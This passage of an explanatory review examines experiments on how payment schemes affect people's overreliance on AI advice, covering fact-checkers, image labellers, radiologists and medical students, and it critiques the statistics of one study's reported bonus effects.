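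Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, got a similar result from a much larger experiment. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants could earn an extra 75 pence by finishing in the most accurate 10 percent. This group corrected the figures slightly more often than the other half, but was no more accurate.

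Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already doing their best, or that the prize was too small or seemed out of reach. It was worth only about 7.5 pence to an average participant, on top of £1.95 for the task. Lack of knowledge may also have limited the prize's effect. Participants caught 82 percent of misspelled or invented figures and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Someone who doesn't understand those rules can spend longer checking the table and still miss the error.

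Participants in that experiment rejected fewer suggestions when Beck and colleagues required them to type in the right figure after each rejection. Avoiding this small effort evidently mattered more to them than a one-in-ten chance of a 75 pence bonus.

### Evidence without a verdict

The type of help had a clearer effect than the bonus because it changed the information people had. When the AI gives a verdict and an argument for it, people can spend the extra time reading the argument, which may only make a wrong verdict more convincing. If it gives quotations instead, people have to interpret them, and the quotations can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

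An earlier fact-checking study had similar results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict, some saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and others had no help. When ChatGPT was wrong, people were right 35 percent of the time with its explanation, 54 percent with the passages and 49 percent without help. When ChatGPT was right, they were right 87 percent of the time with its explanation, 79 percent with the passages and 61 percent without help. By the formula above, discrimination was 22 points with explanations, 33 with passages and 10 without help. The explanations therefore helped less than the passages did, but people took only about one minute per claim with them, compared with two and a half with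 the passages. These figures are rough because each group had only 16 people.

Showing two possible answers seems to be a partial remedy at best. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Jain directed, tested this by showing people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but it doesn't meet Jain and colleagues' earlier definition, because people did no worse than they had without help. But people tended to settle on the first answer, even when the second was correct.

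Quotations no longer raised accuracy significantly in the later round, when participants were more practised. Showing participants the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. Jain and colleagues did not repeat the bonus in that round, so they can't tell whether it would have made skilled fact-checkers more willing to overrule the AI.

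## A bonus for answering without the AI

The fact-checkers' bonus rewarded a correct answer whether they had worked it out or taken it from the AI. Holstein and colleagues instead paid people extra for correct answers they chose to work out alone. This made people accept the AI's answer much less often, but many seem to have copied it anyway. Their final answers were hardly more accurate.

### How large the bonus should be

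Under the accept-or-solve rule, people accept an aid that is slightly worse than they are because it saves them effort. Holstein and colleagues try to cancel this out with a bonus, θ, for choosing to solve a question alone and getting it right. Accepting pays the same as before, but solving now pays, on average:

P_H × (γ + θ) − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

A person who wants to earn the most, counting effort as a cost, should then accept the aid's answer when

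P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The fraction disappears when θ × P_H equals λ, so the bonus that removes the pull towards the AI is

θ = λ/P_H

A bonus for answering without the AI has to be larger than the amount that would compensate people for the effort, because they make the effort every time but receive the bonus only when they are right.

The person from earlier is right 80 percent of the time, earns 6 cents for a correct answer and would give up 1 cent to avoid solving a question. Their bonus should be 1/0.80, or 1.25 cents. Solving is then worth 0.80 × 7.25 − 1 = 4.8 cents, the same as accepting an aid that is also right 80 percent of the time. They therefore reject the aid that is right 70 percent of the time, which they would have accepted without the bonus.

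A bonus that is too large creates the opposite problem. With a bonus of 5 cents, this person earns 7.8 cents on average by solving without the AI and 6 cents by accepting the answers of a perfect AI, so they would do best to ignore the AI.

The right bonus also depends on how accurate the person is. Someone who is right half the time needs 2 cents to make up for the same effort, so a bonus of 1.25 cents would still leave them inclined to use the AI. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time needs only 1.11 cents, so the same bonus would slightly discourage them from using it.

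### Thirty distorted images in five minutes

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people in the United States, 60 under each of three payment schemes. Participants had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 images distorted with visual noise. They saw each image with the AI's answer and its confidence, which ranged from "very low" to "very high". They could accept the answer or solve the image themselves on a second screen, which listed 16 possible answers and no longer showed the AI's answer.

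The researchers picked ten images that the AI got right and people tend to get wrong, ten for which the reverse was true, and ten on which the two do about equally well. The AI was right on half of the 30 images.

Each scheme paid at most £1.80 on top of a £1 fee:

| | Correct after accepting | Correct after choosing to solve |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 6p |
| Uniform bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI confidence below 50% | 3p | 9p |
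| Targeted bonus, AI confidence 50% or more | 3p | 3p |

To set the uniform bonus, the researchers assumed that solving an image takes 20 seconds. At that speed, someone who solved every image would finish 15 and get about 7.5 right, while someone who accepted every AI answer would get 15 right. Both would earn 45 pence if correct answers paid twice as much when people solved the images themselves.

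Participants were much faster than that. People with the uniform bonus finished 26.9 images on average, or at most 11 seconds per image, even though they chose to solve most of them. At that pace, someone who solved every image and got half of them right would earn about 81 pence, compared with 45 pence for accepting everything. The bonus was therefore far larger than needed to make the two strategies pay the same.

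The targeted scheme also halved the reward for images without a bonus, from 6 pence to 3. This made solving them less worth the effort. As a side effect, by the researchers' rule, people should have relied more on the AI for these images, where it was confident.

### Less acceptance, even where the AI was better

The table shows how often people accepted the AI's answer and how often their final answer was right.

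| | Accepted, no bonus | Accepted, uniform | Accepted, targeted | Right, no bonus | Right, uniform | Right, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| AI better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| About equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

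Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer less often in every category. The targeted bonus lowered acceptance by 9 points where people were better than the AI, as intended, but also by 21 points where the AI was better. The uniform bonus lowered it by 7 and 44 points, respectively. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that both schemes caused underreliance.

There was also little overreliance to remove. Without a bonus, people accepted 73 percent of the AI's answers when it was right and they would probably have been wrong, but only 22 percent when it was wrong and they would probably have been right. The confidence ratings on the screen probably contributed to this 51-point gap. Measured by whether people chose to accept the AI's answer, the gap fell to 39 points with the targeted bonus and 14 with the uniform one.

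If people had really stopped using the AI's good answers, their accuracy on those images should have collapsed. Instead it rose slightly.

### Choosing to solve, then copying

Suppose the AI is 80 percent likely to be right about an image. Under the uniform scheme, a participant who accepts its answer earns 2.4 pence on average. One who chooses to solve, remembers the AI's answer and picks it on the next screen earns 4.8 pence on average, because the scheme pays the bonus for any correct answer on that screen, including one that matches the AI's.

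Holstein and colleagues found that people who had chosen to solve the task themselves still gave the AI's answer 17.3 percent of the time with no bonus, 31.8 percent with the targeted bonus, and 45.4 percent with the uniform bonus. Some participants said they chose to solve to collect the money.

An answer that matches the AI's isn't always copied from it. Someone who recognises a dog and sees that the AI's answer is also "dog" has no reason to choose "solve" when both buttons pay 6 pence, but has a good one when solving pays twice as much. One participant described taking the bonus when "pretty sure and the AI backed it up", which sounds more like confirmation than copying. A bonus can therefore raise the number of matching answers even if everyone looks at the images honestly.

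The images on which the AI was better provide stronger evidence of copying. The AI was right on all ten, so everyone who accepted its answer was right too. Subtracting those cases leaves the people who chose to solve:

no bonus: (81.4 − 73.4)/(100 − 73.4) = 30 percent right

uniform bonus: (84.1 − 29.7)/(100 − 29.7) = 77 percent right

targeted bonus: (87.1 − 52.3)/(100 − 52.3) = 73 percent right

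The researchers had chosen these images because people tend to get them wrong, and a few pence can't have made people that much better at seeing through the noise. Some of the increase comes from people who would otherwise have accepted an answer they agreed with. But with the uniform bonus, people correctly solved 54 percent of *all* the images in this category, which is hard to explain unless many people used the AI's answer.

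Copying also undermines the formula for θ. If copying takes a small effort k, it earns P_AI × (γ + θ) − (1 − P_AI) × β − k on average. Comparing this with honest solving gives a new rule, in which people should copy when

P_AI ≥ P_H − (λ − k)/(γ + θ + β)

This is the original accept-or-solve rule with a larger reward, and the incentive to use the AI returns. Under the uniform scheme, γ + θ is 6 pence, the same as the reward without a bonus. For someone willing to copy, the bonus therefore changed almost nothing except that using the AI's answer took an extra click.

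Under the targeted scheme, copying the AI's answer still paid more than accepting it on images that carried a bonus. An answer with a 40 percent chance of being right was worth 1.2 pence on average if accepted and 3.6 pence if copied. Holstein and colleagues write that copying brought no advantage under this scheme, but that is true only of the images without a bonus. The temptation to copy was weaker mainly because an AI with low confidence is often wrong, which gives people more reason to examine the image themselves.

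### How a one-point gain became significant

The targeted group was one point more accurate than the group without a bonus, and Holstein and colleagues report this as highly significant (t = 5.04, p < 0.001). They also give its size as 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size normally gives

t = 0.087 × √(60/2) = 0.48

Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time.

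The reported value is about ten times larger, and the likely reason is the way the researchers weighted participants. They wanted people who finished more images to count for more, so they gave each person a weight of

n/(p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of images the person finished and p is the share they got right (or, for acceptance, the share on which they accepted the AI's answer). Someone who finished 25 images and got 64 percent right has a weight of about 109.

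Large weights are harmless if only their relative sizes matter, but some software treats them as numbers of people. According to the documentation for statsmodels, a Python statistics library, its weighted t-test assumes the weights add up to the sample size, and a weight works much like repeating an observation that many times. Sixty people with weights of about 109 would then count as roughly 6,500, which would multiply t by the square root of 109, or 10.4. This would raise t from 0.48 to 5.0, almost exactly the published figure. Holstein and colleagues don't name their software, but the same calculation also comes close to their result for the uniform bonus (5.9 against a reported 6.0).

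Without this inflation, the 95 percent interval for the targeted bonus runs from about three points worse to five points better. An experiment would need around 2,000 people per group to detect a one-point gain reliably. The gains of about six and seven points on the images where the AI or people were better are also not statistically significant, with t values of about 1.4. The uniform bonus's apparent harm to accuracy is not significant either.

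The fall in acceptance is still clearly statistically significant after the correction. Acceptance fell by 1.59 standard deviations with the uniform bonus and by 1.34 with the targeted one. These differences give t values of about 8.7 and 7.3, instead of the reported 133 and 97.

The weights also distort the averages. Although the researchers capped the most extreme weights, someone who accepted one answer in 25 gets a weight of 651, while someone who accepted half of them gets 100. People who hardly ever accepted the AI's answer dominate the averages for the bonus groups, which is why the uniform group's overall acceptance in the table, 13.0 percent, is lower than its rate in any of the three categories. Each category has ten images, so a simple average of the three rates is probably closer to the truth. That average is 48 percent without a bonus, 21 percent with the uniform bonus and 33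 percent with the targeted one.

The same simple average puts accuracy at 64 percent without a bonus and 68 percent with the targeted one. That gain of nearly four points, instead of one, would be close to significant. But the category figures are based on at most ten images per person and use the same kind of weights, so they aren't clearly more trustworthy than the overall figure. The targeted bonus may have improved accuracy by a useful amount, but the experiment can't establish that it did.

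The results also don't show that the bonus worked by directing effort to the right images. Holstein and colleagues argue that it did, because the rise in accuracy was statistically significant only on images with a bonus. But the gains were nearly the same, at 1.3 points on images with a bonus and 1.0 points on the rest.

### The cost of deciding when to think

People with the targeted bonus reported a mental load 0.40 points higher than people without a bonus, on an average of 4.18 (p = 0.027). People with the uniform bonus reported a load only 0.02 points higher, even though they chose to solve more often than anyone else. That makes sense if much of their "solving" was copying.

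The targeted group also finished fewer images, averaging 23.6, compared with 25.4 without a bonus and 26.9 with the uniform bonus. Only the difference between the two bonus groups is statistically clear. Holstein and colleagues estimate that mental load accounts for 26 percent of the targeted bonus's effect on the number of images finished, but the interval runs from minus 154 to plus 225 percent, so the estimate is nearly uninformative.

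Multiplying the number of images finished by accuracy gives about 16.3 correct answers per person without a bonus, 17.0 with the uniform bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. An employer with a fixed number of images might accept slightly slower work in return for accuracy, but one paying for five minutes of work would have received slightly fewer correct answers from the targeted group than from either of the others.

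### Knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong

The targeted bonus depends on calibrated confidence, meaning that when the AI is 70 percent confident, it should be right about 70 percent of the time. If the AI were overconfident, the scheme would withhold the bonus on the images where people could catch its mistakes. Holstein and colleagues adjusted their AI's confidence using separate images and tried to select test images to match. Someone using the scheme at work would have to keep checking the calibration as the AI or the cases changed.

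Even perfect calibration is not enough to set the ideal bonus, which also depends on P_H and λ. An image that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for people, as five of the 30 images were. Paying people to work on such images without the AI adds effort for little gain.

The AI's confidence could instead determine who decides a case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether statements were true, for 35 cents per correct answer and a chance to win $20. In one system, the AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people decided the rest without seeing its assessment. Accuracy was 74.7 percent under this system, 74.9 percent when people also saw the AI's assessment of the statements left to them, and 72.3 percent when people judged every statement and always saw the AI's assessment.

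Hiding the AI's answer prevents people from copying it, and doing so had almost no downside in this experiment. The design also leaves people with fewer cases as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than the GPT-4o they used, the best division of work would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every case to the AI.

### Checking that people did the work

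When people can see the AI's answer, an employer who wants to pay a bonus for independent work needs a way to recognise it. Refusing to pay for answers that match the AI's would punish honest people whenever the AI was right. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) propose including a few tasks for which the employer knows the correct answer and deliberately shows a wrong one from the AI. People earn a bonus for getting these tasks right, so anyone who copies the AI misses it.

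Their main concern is what happens to ordinary performance pay as AI improves. Checking an answer pays off only when the answer is wrong, so it becomes less worthwhile as mistakes become rarer. In their simplest example, a person's effort e is also their chance of catching a mistake, and it costs them e²/2. If the AI is wrong with probability p and a correct answer pays R, the person does best by choosing

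e = R × p

To make people catch half of the AI's mistakes, R must be 5 units when the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time and 50 units when it is wrong 1 percent of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that any scheme based only on accuracy has some version of this problem, and that the necessary pay grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

If a share ρ of the tasks contains planted mistakes and a person earns a bonus b for correcting each one, effort becomes ρ × b, assuming the person values money in proportion to its amount. If 5 percent of tasks contain a planted mistake and the bonus is 10 units, people again catch half of the mistakes. The bonuses cost an average of 0.25 units per task, no matter how rarely the AI fails on its own.

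The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the same problem. They suggest that a firm might prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. They add that checking takes less effort when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. A targeted bonus is based on the same idea.

Yin and colleagues tested their proposal in simulations where people respond to money exactly as the model assumes. Real people might learn to recognise the planted mistakes, or begin to distrust the AI's good answers after catching several bad ones. Planted mistakes would also have been a noisy test in Holstein and colleagues' experiment, because at a rate of 5 percent each person would have seen one or two.

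None of this stops people from consulting a chatbot of their own. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, try to detect this by comparing workers' answers. Suppose an AI labels ten images "dog", but three of them show cats. Two careful workers will both label those three "cat", so their labels match more often when compared on the same image than on two different images. Someone who copies the AI says "dog" every time, so their labels match a careful worker's equally often either way. The score is the difference between the two match rates, which is about zero for a copier.

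Zhang and colleagues tested the method with simulated cheaters in two sets of real human labels. It doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers, but it works best when the employer can generate labels with the same model that the copiers use. It can miss people who look at the image first and then blend their own answer with the AI's. It would also struggle with a very accurate AI, because careful workers would have few AI mistakes to agree about and would score close to zero themselves.

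## How experiments pay their participants and how that compares with real work

Few researchers who study how people use AI plan their payments as closely as Holstein and colleagues did. Most are interested in something else, such as explanations or trust, but still have to choose how to pay participants. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed the payment schemes in 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions published up to November 2023. All the papers used crowdworkers, and the review left out studies that used only students or employees.

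### What researchers pay and how they explain it

Researchers mentioned a base payment in 83 of the papers, a bonus in 52 and both in 47. That leaves 36 papers with only a base payment, although Kaur and colleagues report 41. Eight papers don't mention payment.

In 52 of the 97 papers, the researchers reported paying a bonus, but some of these bonuses went to everyone who completed an optional survey, regardless of performance. So in at least 45 papers, the researchers reported no financial reason for participants to be accurate.

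When a bonus depended on performance, it usually rewarded accuracy, but the amounts varied widely. One team paid 5 cents for each correct answer and another paid 50 pence. A third paid $1 for taking part and $5 more for getting over 65 percent right. A fourth paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one.

Researchers rarely explained these amounts. A few cited the minimum wage or the crowdwork platform's recommended rate, but most only stated the base pay, and they discussed bonuses even less. Kaur and colleagues don't count how many papers justified their rates. Researchers gave a purpose for the incentive in 36 papers, mostly to make the decisions more realistic. They discussed how payment might have affected their results in only 12.

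### Choosing a payment scheme in five steps

Kaur and colleagues propose a procedure for designing payments and demonstrate it on a published study in which people planned trips with an AI's help. Participants earned £8 an hour plus 20 pence for each correct answer.

The first step is to decide what the payment is for. Here the goals were fair pay, realistic decisions and accurate planning. The second is to set the base pay, which here was £8, matching the platform's recommendation. Some trips were much harder to plan than others, and participants did worse on those, perhaps because they found them too difficult or thought the pay didn't justify the effort. Paying more for hard trips would help rule out the second explanation, but participants might find it unfair to earn different amounts for the same time. Kaur and colleagues suggest a small trial run to measure the effort and ask people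 what they think of the pay.

The third step is to decide how large the bonus should be, what it should reward, and how to calculate it. Paying extra for correct answers when the AI was wrong would discourage people from copying it. Kaur and colleagues decided against this because the study was meant to measure how people rely on AI without being steered. They kept the bonus for accuracy and added no penalties, since little was at stake in the task. The fourth step is to ask participants afterwards whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them, and the fifth is to consider how the scheme may have shaped the results.

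The third step is harder than it looks because an accuracy bonus also affects how much people rely on the AI. Under the accept-or-solve rule, the larger the bonus, the less willing people are to accept answers from an AI that is less accurate than they are. Any amount will influence reliance, so a researcher who wants to know how travellers would behave has to pick a bonus that matters to participants about as much as a spoiled trip would.

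The bonus in this study may have mattered very little. Participants earned £8.44 an hour on average. If that includes bonuses, the bonuses came to 44 pence an hour, or the reward for about two correct answers.

Kaur and colleagues applied their procedure only to completed studies, so they can't say whether it would have changed the results. The procedure is still a sensible checklist, and their template for reporting payments would make studies easier to compare.

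### Overreliance with and without money at stake

When a study pays participants the same amount regardless of accuracy, some can over-rely on the AI because they can't tell that it is wrong, and others because they have little reason to check. A designer would want to treat these groups differently, since a clearer explanation may help the first and do nothing for the second. Rates of overreliance can also differ considerably between two studies only because one of them paid for accuracy.

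But it would be a mistake to put overreliance down to flat pay in general, because it also appears when people have money at stake. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, tested this with a game instead of a set of questions. The researchers had described their plan for it in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023). In each round a player either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to a partner, in which case it triples. The partner then keeps everything or gives half back. A player who hands over 10 units therefore ends up with 15 or with nothing. With p as the chance that the partner gives half back, handing the money over pays off on average when

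15 × p > 10

which means when p is above two thirds.

Players get a new partner every round. Before one of the rounds, they receive advice based on the new partner's earlier decisions and presented as coming from either an AI or an expert. Sometimes the advice makes little sense. For example, if a partner has given money back in only one round out of five, a player who hands over 10 units can expect to get about 3 back, so the player should ignore advice to hand over the money. A separate group plays without advice, which shows what people do on their own.

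According to *Trust and reliance on AI*, merely knowing that advice came from an AI made people rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted both the information they had and their own assessment. This often cost them money and often harmed other players.

The experiment had no flat-pay group, so money may have reduced overreliance without removing it. There was also no certain right answer, since nobody can know what a partner will do. Overreliance here means going against one's own judgment to follow advice from an untested source. Still, these players had a direct financial reason to think for themselves, as did the fact-checkers who followed the AI's mistakes even though they could earn an extra hour's pay. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, Irlenbusch concludes that people may both underuse good AI and rely too much on poor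 systems.

### What it would take to pay a radiologist for accuracy

In a typical online experiment, people earn a few cents per answer and the researchers already know which answers are right. Someone on a salary earns the same this month whether or not they catch the AI's mistakes, but a serious mistake could get them sued or fired. They may not learn the right answer for years, if at all.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, sometimes with an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was. To score the answers, the researchers needed to know what was wrong with each patient. Medical records were little help because most of the conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly when a radiologist already suspects something.

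The researchers instead asked five experienced chest specialists to read all 324 cases without the AI, and averaged their opinions. For about 30 percent of the main diagnoses, the average was still too close to an even split to give a clear verdict. A hospital that paid for accuracy this way would need five extra readings for every case it scored. If it scored one case in 50, the number of readings would rise by only 10 percent. The specialists would have to read these cases without the AI, or the bonus would partly reward agreeing with the AI.

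The size of the bonus is a bigger problem. Agarwal and colleagues recruited most of the radiologists through companies that charged between $7.50 and $13 per case, and the average case took 2.8 minutes. At those rates, an extra minute of checking costs roughly $2.70 to $4.70 in lost work, though the radiologists presumably received less than the companies charged. If the extra minute raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by two percentage points, a correct diagnosis must earn at least $135 more than a wrong one to make up for the lost work. With one case in 50 scored, the difference on each scored case would have to be fifty times as large, or nearly $7,000.

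Hospitals are unlikely to offer a bonus that depends on a rare, very expensive check of a single decision, but a malpractice claim works a little like such a check. Liability may also depend on how the mistake happened. To use invented numbers, suppose a radiologist expects a mistake to cost $100,000 if they followed the AI and $150,000 if they overruled it, because overruling it looks worse in court. If they are right 90 percent of the time, relying on their own judgment costs them an average of $15,000 per case. Following an AI that is right 85 percent of the time costs the same. They would therefore have reason to follow a less accurate AI, as long as it was right more than 85 percent of the time, even if checking took no effort. A bonus of a few cents per correct answer can't reproduce this pressure because it treats all mistakes alike.

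### A $120 bonus for radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues also offered some of the radiologists a chance to win $120, with better odds the closer their estimates came to the specialists' verdicts. They set the odds so that about 30 percent of people in a trial run would win. The bonus was therefore worth $36 on average, or 60 cents per case for someone who read 60 cases. That is large for an online experiment but small compared with the fee for reading a case.

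The bonus may have made radiologists rely on the AI slightly more. When they had only the X-ray, seeing the AI's estimate moved their own 3.3 percentage points closer to it without the bonus and 5.4 points closer with the bonus. When they also had the patient's clinical history, the figures were 3.4 and 4.5 points. The difference in the X-ray-only case is statistically significant taken alone, but a joint test of all the bonus's effects on this measure is not (p = 0.17).

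Radiologists' estimates were off by about 22 points on average with or without the bonus, although the experiment could have missed an improvement of about two points. The radiologists also showed no sign of spending longer on each case when offered the bonus, whereas bonuses in the apartment-price and fact-checking experiments did make people take more time.

Seeing the AI's estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated it as an independent second opinion. If a radiologist and an AI have both noticed the same shadow on the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between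 two independent opinions. Payment can make someone think harder about a case without teaching them how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own.

The study also allows a rare comparison between an experiment and ordinary work, because other radiologists had diagnosed the same patients when they came to hospital. Those radiologists disagreed with the specialists on 19.4 percent of the main diagnoses, and radiologists working without the AI in the experiment disagreed equally often. Professionals may therefore take about as much care in an experiment as they do at work, even with no patient waiting. The same may not be true of crowdworkers, and the comparison doesn't show that radiologists would use an AI the same way with a real patient.

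### Medical students with three kinds of pay

*Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (Wang, Wei and Xue, 2024) compared flat pay with performance pay among 120 medical students in China. The students read 20 short cases from a bank of medical licensing questions and picked one or two medicines for each, knowing that only one was right. They then saw advice from GPT-4, which had been right on about 74 percent of such questions, and chose again.

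A third of the students earned a flat 3 yuan per case. Another third earned 2 yuan for prescribing one medicine and 4 for prescribing two. The rest earned 6 yuan for prescribing only the right medicine, 4.5 for the right one plus an unnecessary one, 1.5 for a single wrong one and nothing for two wrong ones. The researchers also donated to a children's cancer charity according to how well each choice would have served the patient, so even students on flat pay had some reason to choose well.

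| | Included the right medicine, before advice | After advice | Prescribed two medicines, before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 56.3% | 77.3% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Pay per medicine | 67.3% | 82.5% | 58.1% | 42.9% |
| Pay for accuracy | 66.1% | 77.5% | 26.0% | 9.8% |

Before seeing the AI's advice, students paid for accuracy scored ten points higher than students on flat pay. Chance differences between the groups may explain part of that gap, which falls to about five points and is no longer significant after controlling for ability and other characteristics. After students saw the advice, the gap disappeared. The two groups changed their answers to match the AI's about equally often, in 48 and 49 percent of cases. These rates combine right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether either group was better at telling the two apart.

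Accuracy pay still helped somewhat after the advice, because fewer of the students paid for accuracy added an unnecessary medicine. They prescribed only the right medicine in 69 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent for students on flat pay. It is less clear under which scheme the advice helped most. The 2024 working paper reports the largest fall in unnecessary prescriptions under accuracy pay, but *AI Support Reduces Unnecessary Treatment and Improves Accuracy*, a summary of the later journal version, reports the largest fall under flat pay.

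Ordinary pay can work against good advice. The students paid per medicine prescribed two in 43 percent of cases, although the AI always recommended only one. They hadn't necessarily misjudged the AI, since a second medicine earned them 2 yuan more even when they agreed with its choice. Experiments that pay only for correct answers leave out conflicts like this, which are common wherever people earn more for doing more.

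Neither the radiologists nor the students were treating real patients. Trials that vary professionals' pay while an AI advises them on live cases are hard to find. Kaur and colleagues' review could not have included one because it excluded studies of employees. Pierce and colleagues varied how real car dealerships received their bonuses, but no algorithm advised the sales staff.
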